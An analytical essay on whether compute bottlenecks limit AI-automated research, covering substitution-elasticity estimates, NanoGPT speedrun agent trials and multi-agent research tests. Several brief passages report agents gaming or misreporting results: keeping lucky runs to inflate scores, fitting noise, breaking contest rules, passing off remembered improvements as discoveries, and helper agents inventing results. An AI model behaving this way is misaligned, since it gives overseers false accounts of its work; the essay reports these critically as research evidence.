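K is experiment compute, L is the labour of people and agents, and Y is the pace of progress, all measured as multiples of today's level. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets the importance of compute. The parameter ρ determines how easily one input can replace the other, and the elasticity of substitution is σ = 1/(1 − ρ). When ρ is 0, σ is 1 and the formula becomes the Cobb–Douglas function, Y = K^α · L^(1−α), in which every tenfold increase in labour multiplies the pace of progress by the same factor.

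When ρ is negative, there is a ceiling. Suppose compute stays at 1 while labour grows without limit. L^ρ then shrinks towards zero, which leaves

highest possible Y = α^(1/ρ)

In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson calculates the ceiling with equal weights, α = 0.5. Economists have estimated an elasticity of substitution of about 0.7 between labour and capital in American manufacturing, which corresponds to ρ = −0.4. The ceiling is then 0.5^(−2.5), or about 5.7, so even an unlimited supply of researchers would make progress only about six times as fast. The table shows how the ceiling changes with ρ.

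| ρ | σ | Pace with 10 times the labour | With 100 times | With 1,000 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 10.4 | 32 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | None |

Changing ρ from −0.4 to 0 makes little difference with ten times the labour, but makes a more than sixfold difference with a thousand times the labour.

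The weight α also matters, perhaps more than Davidson suggests. If a company buys the most cost-effective mix of inputs, α equals compute's share of its combined spending on compute and salaries. By the estimate used above for the returns to research, salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model, so α might be nearer two thirds. With ρ = −0.4, an α of two thirds lowers the ceiling from 5.7 to 2.8.

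The formula can overstate how much agents speed up research, for two reasons. First, it uses Y for the pace of progress, but Y is better understood as research effort, and doubling effort may less than double the pace. Second, agents also run on chips, so a company that moves a fifth of its experiment compute to running agents reduces K to 0.8.

The supply of compute is growing. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. But a company can start a thousand agents much faster than it can build a data centre, so treating compute as fixed is a reasonable approximation for the first months after a sudden increase in research labour.

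### Two estimates from the same companies

Data from factories is a poor guide to AI research, so Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from data on AI companies in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Their 27 observations each cover one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

Their method assumes that each company chooses the cheapest mix of staff and compute for the research it wants to do. When compute gets cheaper relative to wages, the company buys more compute per employee, and the size of this response reveals the elasticity:

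ln(K/L) = σ · ln(w/r) + constant

Here w is the average wage and r is the price of a unit of compute. If wages double relative to the price of compute, a company with σ = 0.7 buys 62% more compute per employee, while one with σ = 2.58 buys six times as much as before.

Compute became far cheaper relative to wages, and companies bought so much of it that its share of their spending rose. In the first version of the analysis, the estimated elasticity of substitution between labour and compute (σ) is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. At that value, labour and compute are good substitutes, and limited compute puts no ceiling on the pace of research.

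In the second version, Whitfill and Wu count experiments instead of computation. As models grow, a useful test may have to grow too, so they define the number of near-frontier experiments as

E = x · K/T

T is the compute used to train frontier models, and x measures how far researchers can extrapolate from smaller runs. If they can learn what they need from runs a thousandth the size of a frontier run, x is 1,000. Near-frontier experiments became more expensive relative to wages, because training runs grew faster than the price of compute fell. Companies kept paying for them, which suggests that extra staff couldn't replace them. The estimated elasticity of substitution between researchers and these experiments, σ, is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, hiring more researchers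 without running more near-frontier experiments would not speed up research.

The data cannot show which version is right, because the price of compute fell during the same years that training runs grew. Companies may have bought more compute per employee because it was cheaper or because bigger models needed bigger tests. A period in which compute got cheaper but training runs stopped growing would help separate the two explanations, but there was no such period in those years.

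Whitfill and Wu had no record of research compute, the most important variable, so they assumed it was a third of training compute for every company and year, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. This makes K/T constant, so the second version assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. They acknowledge that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. Epoch AI's accounts suggest that OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other R&D compute as on final training runs in 2024. Being wrong by the same factor every year wouldn't affect either estimate of σ, but a change in the true ratio over the decade would.

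The first estimate is also sensitive to the choice of data. It falls to 1.49 with only the years since 2020, and to 0.89 with another way of calculating compute prices. An elasticity of 0.89 implies a ceiling, but with equal weights that ceiling is over 300 times today's pace, too high to matter for a long time. The second estimate stays near or below zero in every check.

Whitfill and Wu say the first version has somewhat better data. But accounting for the size of training runs completely changed the result, which shouldn't have happened if the first version were correct. This is a good reason to distrust the first version, but it doesn't show that the second is right, because training compute rose along with many other things that could have affected how companies spent their money. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence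 Explosion* (2026), which presents a more recent model of automated research, leaves the role of experiment compute to future work.

### Five decades of computing and AI research

Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, used a Cobb–Douglas function to combine the total computing power installed in the United States with the number of computer scientists and systems analysts. They gave compute a weight of 0.2, because pay accounts for about 80% of the value added by American R&D firms. They then compared the results with papers, patents, chess ratings and scores on machine learning benchmarks.

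With a weight of 0.2, compute must double five times for output to double. Computing power doubled about every two years, and papers and patents about every ten, so the model fits the paper and patent counts fairly well over five decades. Benchmark results improved much faster, doubling every 2.5 to 3 years by Douglas and Verstyuk's index. They suggest that AI's share of all computing grew, which would mean their data understate the compute behind recent progress.

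The weight of 0.2 on compute comes from an industry that spends most of its money on people. Leading AI companies spend more on compute, so 0.2 may be too low for them. At that weight, compute would hardly limit them, since ten times the labour would raise output 6.3-fold and halving compute would lower it by only 13%. With a weight of two thirds, ten times the labour would raise output only 2.2-fold. The Cobb–Douglas form also fixes σ at 1, which rules out a ceiling by assumption, so this work cannot test for one.

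*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* uses the same form to reach a very different conclusion. When Whitfill and his co-authors add labour to their model, halving compute growth still slows the growth of agents' time horizons by about 45%, compared with 50% when compute is the only research input. Part of this effect comes from smaller final training runs, which extra researchers could not directly make up for.

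### Davidson's case for a looser limit

Davidson thinks ρ for AI research is probably between −0.2 and 0, which puts the ceiling at 32 or higher. In his Forethought essay he first argues that estimates from other industries are weak evidence, because they generally come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, while automated research could raise it a thousandfold or more. Under the formula, doubling labour at fixed compute speeds up progress by 38% if ρ is −0.4 and by 41% if ρ is 0, a difference that could easily go undetected in ordinary economic data.

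The estimated limits also tend to be weaker over longer periods. The economist Charles Jones has suggested that a business cannot make good use of many new workers at first, but eventually develops methods that suit its new mix of inputs. Davidson expects fast-thinking agents to reorganise research in days or weeks, rather than the years people would take. That seems optimistic, since finding out which new methods work also requires experiments.

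Studies of factories measure the effect of adding workers, but AI labour could also become smarter and faster. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster a company would progress if all its researchers were as good as its best one instead of its median one. The median answer was six times. If that is roughly right, it is hard to believe that unlimited numbers of still better researchers could speed up progress by at most six times.

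His most practical argument is that agents can get more experiments, or better ones, from the same chips. They could test ideas on smaller models, design experiments more carefully, stop hopeless runs early and make the code more efficient. Each effectively increases K. If agents could halve the compute each experiment needs, the ceiling at ρ = −0.4 would double to 11.3.

Some of these savings will run out. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of low-level code that already uses a chip at 50% efficiency, which can improve by at most a factor of two. Early stopping also discards some good ideas, such as optimisers that outperform others only late in training. Shrinking test runs could save the most computing power, because runs can differ in size by a factor of a thousand, but only if the small runs' results hold for larger runs.

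Better algorithms also let researchers run more experiments with the same compute, since models of a given ability need less of it. Whitfill and Wu point out that this doesn't help if experiments have to be near the frontier, because the same improvement applies to the frontier model and the ratio K/T stays the same. Davidson replies that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of possible near-frontier experiments has fallen over the past decade, yet algorithmic progress hasn't slowed.

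This is good evidence against an elasticity of zero, which would mean that more researchers could not have made up for fewer experiments. It is weaker evidence against a moderate limit, because the leading companies may have gained a larger share of the world's chips, and because some of the measured progress came from using existing methods at larger scale, which would not continue if compute stopped growing.

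Davidson chose his range for ρ by judgement, working backwards from the ceilings he finds plausible. Based on his list of possible savings and conversations with researchers, he considers a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible. He also accepts that compute may become a serious constraint once labour has grown by several orders of magnitude. He gives only a 10 to 40% chance that effective training compute could grow 100,000-fold within a year without more hardware.

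### A company with slower researchers

Another argument for a looser limit is based on the effect of reducing labour. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* describes a hypothetical company with the same total compute as a real AI company but a fifth as many employees, who are less capable and work 50 times more slowly. On this argument, if that company would make much less progress, a company with many more and faster researchers should make correspondingly more.

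The constant-elasticity formula doesn't have this symmetry. If working slowly counts as less labour, the slow company has 1/250 of the usual amount. With ρ = −0.4 and equal weights, it would progress 57 times more slowly than the real company, while a company with 250 times the usual labour would progress only 4.4 times faster. It may look like a strange coincidence that labour is so much more valuable just below today's level than just above it.

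But companies choose how much compute to buy for the staff they have. A company with very slow researchers would have bought fewer chips, because it could not have kept so many busy. Some asymmetry around the current mix of staff and compute is therefore likely. The thought experiment is more persuasive against very low ceilings, which imply that today's researchers already get nearly everything they can from their chips.

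### Whether small runs can replace large ones

In an essay for Epoch AI, Henry Josephson considers whether key algorithmic improvements transfer from small models to large ones a central question in the debate about rapid software progress. Whitfill and Wu's notation represents this issue with x, and their results don't change as long as x is fixed, however large it is. But if agents learned to extrapolate from runs a thousandth the size of a frontier run, while people needed runs a hundredth the size, the company could run ten times as many useful experiments.

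Small tests can make a bad idea look good. For example, some optimisers had an advantage over AdamW that shrank as models grew. A company can catch such errors by retesting the best performers at larger scale, as the team that discovered the Lion optimiser did. This takes more compute, but only for the few ideas that pass the small tests.

Small-scale tests can also make a good idea look bad, and then nobody tests it at a larger size. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports on interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. One of them gave generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and another tries to tell them from real ones, as an example of a technique that may need scale to work. Another example was reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements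 of its answers. It works on GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2, so a thousand times as many tests on models the size of GPT-2 might never have revealed its value.

Small runs should be a reasonable guide to changes that save the same proportion of compute at every size, as the smaller refinements of the Transformer seem to. They would also have shown that the Transformer was better than older networks, though they would have understated its advantage. Methods that depend on abilities a small model lacks are the hardest to judge from small runs. Such methods may be common in post-training, where the model has to be good enough at a task to learn from its attempts.

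Small runs can therefore replace large ones for much routine tuning and for first tests of many new architectures. They are least reliable for the rare methods that open up a new way of using large models. Agents could make small runs more reliable by finding the smallest size at which a given idea gives a clear result, as one of the interviewed researchers also suggested. The agents would still need some large runs to check their predictions.

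### What researchers expect with more labour or less compute

The five researchers gave their estimates in March 2024, before agents could do much of this work. The interviewers asked them to imagine that their company had 30 digital copies of every employee, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, giving it 900 times the usual labour. In this scenario, compute for experiments kept growing at its usual rate, and there was enough extra compute to run the copies.

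The researchers thought overall progress might be between 2 and 20 times as fast, but they were very uncertain. Most said the main constraint was the time experiments take to run. One said there was already a backlog of jobs waiting for chips, so more labour wouldn't speed things up enormously. Small experiments would gain the most, because writing their code usually takes longer than running them. Fine-tuning, which adapts a trained model to a narrower task, also uses little compute, so one researcher expected the copies to produce many more specialised models.

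Forethought reports disagreement about how much better the choice of experiments could get. One view is that good researchers already choose well and that noise in the results limits further improvement. Another is that a few experiments are worth far more than the rest and that automated researchers might find more of them. Forethought also reports disagreement about bugs. If a bug means only a coding error, large runs lose little time to bugs, because researchers catch most errors at a smaller scale. If it also means running a well-coded experiment to answer a confused question, avoiding bugs could save a great deal of compute.

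With equal weights and 900 times the labour, a twofold speed-up corresponds to a ρ of about −1 and a twentyfold speed-up to a ρ just below zero. The interviews are therefore consistent with almost the whole disputed range of ρ. The interviewers found all five researchers through their own professional networks and think the group best represents people who expect fairly rapid progress.

More opinions could still help if researchers collected them systematically. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The answers would help estimate the weight on each input but would be of little use for estimating the ceiling, because doubling the labour has nearly the same effect for every ρ between −0.4 and 0.

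Ho and Whitfill argue that experiments are the best way to get stronger evidence. A company could run a useful one without a hundredfold increase in labour by varying teams' compute, as suggested earlier, and giving one team a hundredth of its usual amount. That team would have the same ratio of labour to compute as a company with a hundred times the staff. If doubling both inputs doubles the pace, the formula predicts that the team would work about 26 times more slowly at ρ = −0.4, 17 times more slowly at −0.2 and 10 times more slowly at 0. These differences are large enough to measure, provided the team has time to change its methods and cannot borrow results from colleagues with more chips. The company would also have to test the team's best ideas at full scale, since a team with so little compute might find mostly improvements that work only in small models.

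## How much AI agents gain from running more experiments

Several groups have let agents work for days or weeks on a single training problem, and the results show how quickly the gains shrink as agents run more experiments. The most useful evidence comes from a public contest, because people had already worked on the same problem for two years.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

In the NanoGPT speedrun, contestants try to train a small language model to a validation loss of 3.28 on the FineWeb collection of web text as fast as possible, using eight H100 chips. They start from a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 and can change the architecture, optimiser, settings and low-level code. Each record is a new version of the training code that beats the previous best, so it builds on all the earlier ones.

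Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contestants set 77 records and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up. In April 2026 METR classified all 77 records with the help of a coding agent. Ideas that contestants took directly from a paper or software library made training 6.7 times faster. Ideas they adapted from elsewhere made it a further 3.0 times faster, and ideas they invented made it a further 1.6 times faster. Most of the gain came from changes that METR rated shallow or moderate. One contestant made training 30% faster mainly by switching to a newly released library.

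Only one of the first 20 records came from an invention, the Muon optimiser, but the developers of much larger models later adopted it. About a third of the later records came from inventions, presumably because contestants had already used most of the techniques they could borrow.

Four records from late 2025 and early 2026 credit an AI system alongside a person. One system, Station, found that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting, a bug that people had missed for months. METR rated none of the four records as deep, but they were much like other recent records, and four cases are too few to show that agents produce shallower ideas than people. METR also couldn't tell how closely people had directed the agents, how much compute the agents had used or how many attempts had failed.

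### The expenditure horizon

In July 2026 METR proposed comparing agents with people on problems like this one by measuring an agent's expenditure horizon, the budget at which the agent and a person would make the same improvement. The agent does better than the person below that budget and worse above it. The measure only works if agents progress quickly at first and then slow down more than people do, as they have on several earlier tests.

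To estimate how much people achieve for the money, METR interviewed two of the most prolific contestants about six of their records. The six records took 142 hours and made training 9.8% faster in total, or about 14 hours for each 1%. METR also had a language model estimate the effort behind every record from the code and the discussion around it. The model's figures were too low for the six records METR could check, so METR scaled them all up by 58%. METR settled on 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour, for each 1% gain. On this basis, the first 82 records took about 1,650 hours of work, worth about $250,000. These estimates leave out the work of outside researchers whose ideas contestants borrowed.

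The effort needed for a 1% gain hardly changed while training time fell from three minutes to one and a half. In the Jones law of motion, this puts β close to zero, meaning that ideas did not get noticeably harder to find. METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range, and the estimates of effort are rough. The two contestants said they had spent most of their time on ideas that failed. Each had spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on computing, and one told METR, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." This is plausible for a model that trains in two minutes, but much less plausible for a large model.

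METR then ran six models as agents, starting from record 78, which takes 85.56 seconds. Each could spend up to $10,000 over five days, including the cost of running the model, and had 32 H100s for experiments. Afterwards METR re-ran each claimed improvement at least 40 times, because training times and losses vary by chance.

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found no real improvements. Their scores rose during the runs only because they kept their luckiest results, so their horizons were $0. The other four models had horizons of $600 to $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 had the longest, followed by GPT-5.5 at $2,300. By the end, Opus 4.8 had made training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1%. At METR's rate, people could have achieved the same speedups for about $3,750 and $2,500, respectively.

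The contest's maintainer would have accepted the changes behind about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and half of GPT-5.5's. Some of the rest came from changes that depended too closely on the exact target loss of 3.28, such as freezing part of the model once its loss was within 0.001 of that figure. The maintainer liked GPT-5.5's overhaul of the data-loading code, but described the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs". GPT-5.5 had produced about 650 variants, most of them combinations of the same few settings.

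Experiments made up 70 to 90% of the cost of most runs, and METR thinks the agents used many of them inefficiently. A more efficient set-up would reach the same gains for less money. But because the agents' curves had flattened, METR doesn't expect such a set-up to lengthen the horizons dramatically or raise the final speed-up.

The horizons depend heavily on what human work costs. If a 1% gain cost only $1,000, Opus 4.8's horizon would be $120, and if it cost $10,000, the horizon would be $14,400. But if the cost estimate were four times too low for the whole contest, the total human effort would also rise to about $1 million. Opus 4.8's horizon would be between 1% and 2% of the total with or without that error, so this percentage is more reliable than the dollar figures.

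The choice of starting point also affects the result. Record 78 included some work by agents, so the easiest improvements may already have been made. METR had tried an older starting point, record 12, but left those runs out because the models seemed to draw on later records from their training data. Opus 4.7, for example, wrote that it would apply "known speedrun improvements".

### Newer models and longer runs

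Prime Intellect, a company that trains models and builds tools for autonomous research, used a different track of the contest. Contestants there may change only the optimiser and related settings, and they try to reach the target loss in the fewest training steps. The time each step takes doesn't count, so a method can win without making training any faster.

In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 carried out about 10,000 training runs over two weeks. Opus 4.7 got down to 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the best human entry. The agents could read other contestants' submissions and relied on them. In one round, Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, and neither agent improved on the baseline. After human contestants later overtook them, the agents regained the lead by combining and tuning the methods those contestants had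 just published.

The agents also made mistakes that one would expect given Wen and colleagues' work on optimisers. They often tested a new optimiser without first retuning the learning rate, so they may have dropped good ideas. Prime Intellect's staff intervened about 100 times, mostly to check on progress, but sometimes because an agent had broken the rules or kept returning to one method.

Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes a larger test of 18 models over 153 runs. This time the agents had no internet access. They started from a baseline of 3,290 steps, while the best human entry, still awaiting acceptance, needed 2,600. To claim a record, an agent had to train the model eight times on fixed random seeds and get an average loss below the target. The table gives the best results of eight of the 18 models, from Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*. The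 last two columns are calculated from the others.

| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Steps at the end | Days | Steps saved on the first day | Steps saved per day afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 | 280 | 37 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 | 245 | 66 |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 3.6 | 165 | 75 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 3.0 | 110 | 81 |
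| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 6.1 | 130 | 23 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | 3,100 | 3,058 | 3.4 | 190 | 18 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 3,240 | 3,232 | 3.7 | 50 | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 1.1 | 56 | – |

Newer models did much better than older ones. Fable 5 got further in one day than Opus 4.8 did in three. It saved as many steps in the following week as on the first day, and by the end it had closed 82% of the gap between the baseline and the best human entry. But all the models in the table that ran for several days slowed down after the first day.

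The later results somewhat overstate how well a typical run does, because Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs per model and continued the best one only if it looked promising. The runs also lasted different lengths of time, and GPT-5.5 might have improved with another week. It had reached 2,950 in the earlier test, where it had more time and access to human submissions.

Running more experiments does not explain the differences between models. When Prime Intellect compared the models after equal numbers of experiments instead of equal time, the ranking barely changed. Almost every model found the same successful ideas, but the weaker ones often abandoned an idea after a single run, or after a crash their own code had caused. The stronger ones repeated borderline tests with other random seeds and retried failed ideas when the rest of the recipe had changed. In about 100 of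 the runs, 62 agents measured the noise themselves instead of relying on the figure they were given, which was slightly too high. These were mostly the more successful runs. In terms of the drug-screening model, the better agents made their tests more valid.

No run produced a fundamentally new method, although Fable 5 came within 5% of the human record without seeing it. In *Prime Agent*, Karten, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave three models software that made it easier to write simulations and analysis tools. The agents used it to test optimisers on artificial data before using compute on training, but their final records were about the same as with other software.

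### Ten thousand experiments on one task

*Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (Li, 2026) contains enough data to fit a curve. Two agents, based on Claude Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, spent 27 days designing models that recognise collisions in dashcam videos. They chose from 108,000 combinations of components and settings, plus some continuous settings, and completed 10,469 experiments. Li measured each model by its average precision, a score from 0 to 1.

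Much of the improvement over those 27 days came from people fixing bugs. One bug had contaminated the test data for 8,730 experiments, and another had made the software ignore the agents' choice of training objective. This was much like the bug that Station found in the speedrun, but here the agents carried on for thousands of experiments without noticing. Li therefore fitted the main curve only to the 3,003 experiments that came after the last fix:

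best score after N experiments = a − b · N^(−c)

Here a is the highest score the search could ever reach, and b · N^(−c) is the gap that remains after N experiments. Li estimated c at 0.11. If the agents run k times as many experiments, the gap shrinks by a factor of k^c, so to halve it they need

k^0.11 = 2

k = 2^(1/0.11) ≈ 545

After 3,003 experiments, halving the gap again would take about 1.6 million. Ten times as many experiments would close only 22% of it.

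This result is fragile, because the exponent depends on where the curve levels off. Li gives 0.994 as the limit for the agents' search. The best score rose from 0.9852 after 50 experiments to 0.9901 after 500, which more than halves the gap to that limit. Using only those two points, c would be about 0.35, and halving the gap would take about 7 times as many experiments, rather than 545 times as many. The exponent fitted to the whole 27 days was similar, at 0.34, but that curve includes the jumps from the bug fixes. The scores are also hard to reconcile, because Li reports 0.9245 for the best model overall but more than 0.98 throughout the analysis of the curve.

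Li also compared the agents with random search. After 50 experiments, models built from random choices had reached 0.9648, compared with the agents' 0.9852, and the random search levelled off at 0.976. The agents therefore searched among better models. When Li shuffled the agents' experiments into a random order, high scores appeared sooner than in the original order. Shuffling would have this effect if the agents' later proposals were better than their early ones, because it would move some of the good ones forward, so the result doesn't show that the agents chose badly.

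Most of the agents' success came from choosing V-JEPA 2, a component that extracts information from video. All 100 of the best models used it. Random search also found it easily, because it was one of only six options. After that, the agents were mostly refining a good design, so their slow progress is not surprising.

One task can't establish a general law, and this one differs from most machine learning research because its score cannot exceed 1. Gains had to flatten eventually, whereas training efficiency has no such limit in sight. The agents also chose from a fixed list for most of the campaign, so they could rarely try a new direction. But early gains followed by slow refinement are common. *Deep Researcher Agent* (Zhang, 2026) reports a project in which an agent ran over 200 experiments and made most of its gains in the first 50.

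### One agent or a team

Karpathy's autoresearch gave similar results when it was used to improve the training of a small language model. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) reports that the agent tried about 700 changes in two days and kept about 20, which together made training to the level of GPT-2 about 11% faster. About one trial in 35 succeeded, and the average success was worth a little over half a per cent. Most of the changes it kept were adjustments to settings, such as AdamW's constants. The agent also counted some changes of random seed as improvements, which suggests that it was partly fitting the noise in its five-minute test.

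*AUTOSCIENTISTS* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026) compared autoresearch, which uses a single agent, with a team of nine agents on the same kind of task. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4.6. On the team, three agents proposed experiments and six ran them. They criticised one another's proposals, shared their results and reorganised when progress stalled. The measure was bits per byte, a form of prediction error. From the ordinary starting point of 0.998, the team reached 0.978 after 34 experiments and the single agent after 65.

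The difference was larger when the single agent and the team both started from code that the team had already improved over 50 experiments. The single agent tried 100 more changes, mostly to settings the team had already tuned, and none of them helped. The team tried 93 and accepted seven, which improved the score from 0.9777 to 0.9730, although one of the seven was only a new measurement of the starting code. The team's first successful change altered the order of two steps in the attention mechanism, and the single agent never proposed it.

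The team also slowed down, gaining about one-eighth as much per experiment in this second stage as in its first 50 experiments. It used more language-model tokens than the single agent, so the comparison matches the number of experiments but not the tokens. Extra agents alone did not produce the team's result. When Gao and colleagues stopped the agents from seeing one another's results, they reached only 0.9833 with the same compute, worse than the normal team's 0.9777.

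Gao and colleagues also measured the effect of adding GPUs. Compared with one GPU, two cut the time per experiment by a factor of 1.52 and four by a factor of 2.18. The time did not fall further because the agents still took as long to think. Under Amdahl's law, these figures imply that training runs originally took about 70% of the time. Even with unlimited GPUs, the team would therefore be only three to four times faster than with one, unless the agents also thought faster or planned further ahead.

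### The apple-picking model

Cunningham and Shetty offer an explanation for why agents can beat experts at first and then stall. They compare research to picking apples from a tree. People can reach every apple, but slowly. A robot is cheaper and quicker, but it can only reach the lower branches. Let h be the share of apples within the robot's reach. If H is the money spent on people and A the money spent on agents, then

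share of apples left = h · e^(−uH − vA) + (1 − h) · e^(−uH)

where u and v are the rates at which people and agents find apples. Only spending on people reduces the second term, which stands for the upper branches.

Suppose that agents can reach 30% of the apples, and that u is 1 and v is 10 when spending is in millions of dollars. With $135,000, agents would pick 22% of the apples and people 13%. With $343,000, each would pick 29%, so this is the agents' expenditure horizon. Beyond it, people would pick more, because agents can never pick more than 30%. A company with a larger budget should switch back to people well before the horizon, at $135,000 in this example, where agents and people would each pick the same number of apples with another dollar.

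Running more experiments per dollar raises v, so the agents reach their limit sooner, but the limit changes only when h does. One agent may therefore achieve as much as a person does in a week, while two such agents achieve much less than two people. Cunningham and Shetty estimate that, as of March 2026, an agent contributes between a week and a month of a professional's work to a well-studied problem. METR's later estimate for Opus 4.8 is lower, at $3,300, or 22 hours of work at $150 an hour.

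The model also implies that agents change the level of progress but not its rate. The equation assumes that people remove a constant fraction of the remaining apples for each dollar, so once the agents have finished, people continue at the same proportional rate from a higher level. Each new generation of AI models can reach a little higher, so it should produce another one-time jump.

How much agents gain depends on the problem. Cunningham and Shetty expect pretraining to have relatively few easy improvements, because testing whether a change works at full scale is expensive. Agents should do better where tests are quick. For example, Google's AlphaEvolve made an important piece of code for training Gemini models 23% faster, and another system, TTT-Discover, beat the best human version of a piece of GPU code by more than 15%. These gains are much larger than those agents made starting from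 record 78 of the speedrun, although a faster piece of code speeds up only the part of training that uses it.

In another version of the model, picking apples makes the next robot taller. Progress can then continue without people if

k · f(h) > 1

where f(h) is the density of apples at the robot's present reach, and k is how much each additional apple raises the reach of the next generation. Self-sustaining progress therefore requires plenty of improvements just beyond what agents can already find. Cunningham and Shetty present this as a proof of concept and don't estimate k or f.

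### How well the model fits

The results support the idea that an agent's reach matters more than the number of experiments it runs. On the speedrun, Opus 4.1 gained nothing with the same budget that Opus 4.8 used to gain about 1.5%. In Gao and colleagues' test, the single agent found nothing in 100 attempts after a team had already found the easier improvements. Muse Spark 1.1 nearly stopped improving after its first day. METR also found that a 1% gain took people about the same effort throughout the period, which fits the model's assumption of constant proportional returns to human effort.

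It is less clear that agents hit a fixed limit. The newer models in METR's runs gained roughly the same amount each time their spending doubled, up to thousands of dollars, so returns fell steeply but gains continued. Fable 5 was still finding improvements after a week. Slow gains that never quite end would fit both the best-of-N arithmetic for drug screening and a tree with unreachable branches equally well.

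An agent's reach also depends on how its language model is used. A team of agents found six or seven improvements that a single agent with the same language model missed. Cunningham and Shetty allow for this by saying that stalled agents need either stronger language models or better software around them. But this makes their own model harder to refute, because they define a low apple as any improvement that an agent can find. Their model is informative only if someone estimates an agent's reach on one problem and uses it to predict the result on another.

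### Repeated jumps and lasting acceleration

Even if each model generation gives only a one-time jump, frequent jumps could look like a lasting acceleration. Suppose human research triples algorithmic efficiency every year, and a new generation of agents arrives every three months and adds a one-time gain of 10%. The four gains multiply to 1.46, so efficiency rises 4.4-fold a year instead of threefold. On a logarithmic scale, progress is about 35% faster, and it stays that way as long as equally useful generations keep arriving. If each generation added only 1%, close to what METR's best agents achieved on the speedrun, progress would be less than 4% faster.

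Cunningham and Shetty expect overall progress to look smooth because developers release models often and improve the software around them between releases, and because agents also help people with their own research. Every human discovery can also create new work for agents, which the basic model leaves out. In Prime Intellect's earlier test, agents failed to improve the baseline with their own new ideas, but they made progress again once people had published new optimisers for them to combine and tune. If this is typical, even agents that stop improving would keep adding something to each human idea, and the gain would last as long as people kept having ideas.

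Researchers could help separate these explanations by running one old model on each new human record in the speedrun, with the same budget every time. If the model found almost nothing after the first attempt, the acceleration would depend on new generations of models. If it kept finding improvements in each new record, agents would be adding to the rate of progress even without getting better. The model would have to be trained before the records appeared and kept off the internet, since METR's runs from record 12 showed how easily an agent can present a remembered improvement as a discovery.

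## Controlled studies of AI on open-ended research and expert work

The agents in the NanoGPT speedrun had a number to improve, so they could tell within minutes whether a change had worked. Researchers often have no such number. They have to decide what would count as an answer to their question, and whether a disappointing result is due to a bad idea or a bad experiment. Several groups have tested how well agents, and people with AI tools, do this less structured work.

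### Two questions from unpublished papers

The most direct test is *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). It was designed to avoid two weaknesses of earlier tests. Benchmarks with automatic scoring leave out open-ended work, and acceptance at a conference is weak evidence of a paper's quality. When two committees at the machine learning conference NeurIPS reviewed the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also submit many generated papers and report only those accepted.

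Kirgis and colleagues instead gave agents the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2026 but not yet published, so the agents could neither remember the answers nor look them up. One question was whether developers can control a language model's personality traits by changing its parameters. The other was how to detect, without knowing the correct answers, when a model for tabular data becomes less accurate because the data have changed. A researcher from each original team then reviewed the agent's paper as if for a conference.

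Both agents used Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, including a one-day extension, $3,000 to spend on the language model, a separate GPU allowance, and internet access. They could also send drafts to AI reviewers. The human reviewers rejected both papers.

| Criterion (highest possible score) | Personality traits | Alarm for tabular data |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (4) | 1 | 2 |
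| Significance (4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (6) | 2 (reject) | 1 (strong reject) |
| Reviewer's confidence (5) | 4 | 5 |

The agents handled the practical work well. They surveyed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired rented GPU machines that kept crashing. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the agents' software, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. Before the test, nine of eleven colleagues predicted that an agent would get stuck in errors it couldn't resolve. The agents also reported their results honestly. Helper agents invented or misreported results five times, but the main agent caught every case.

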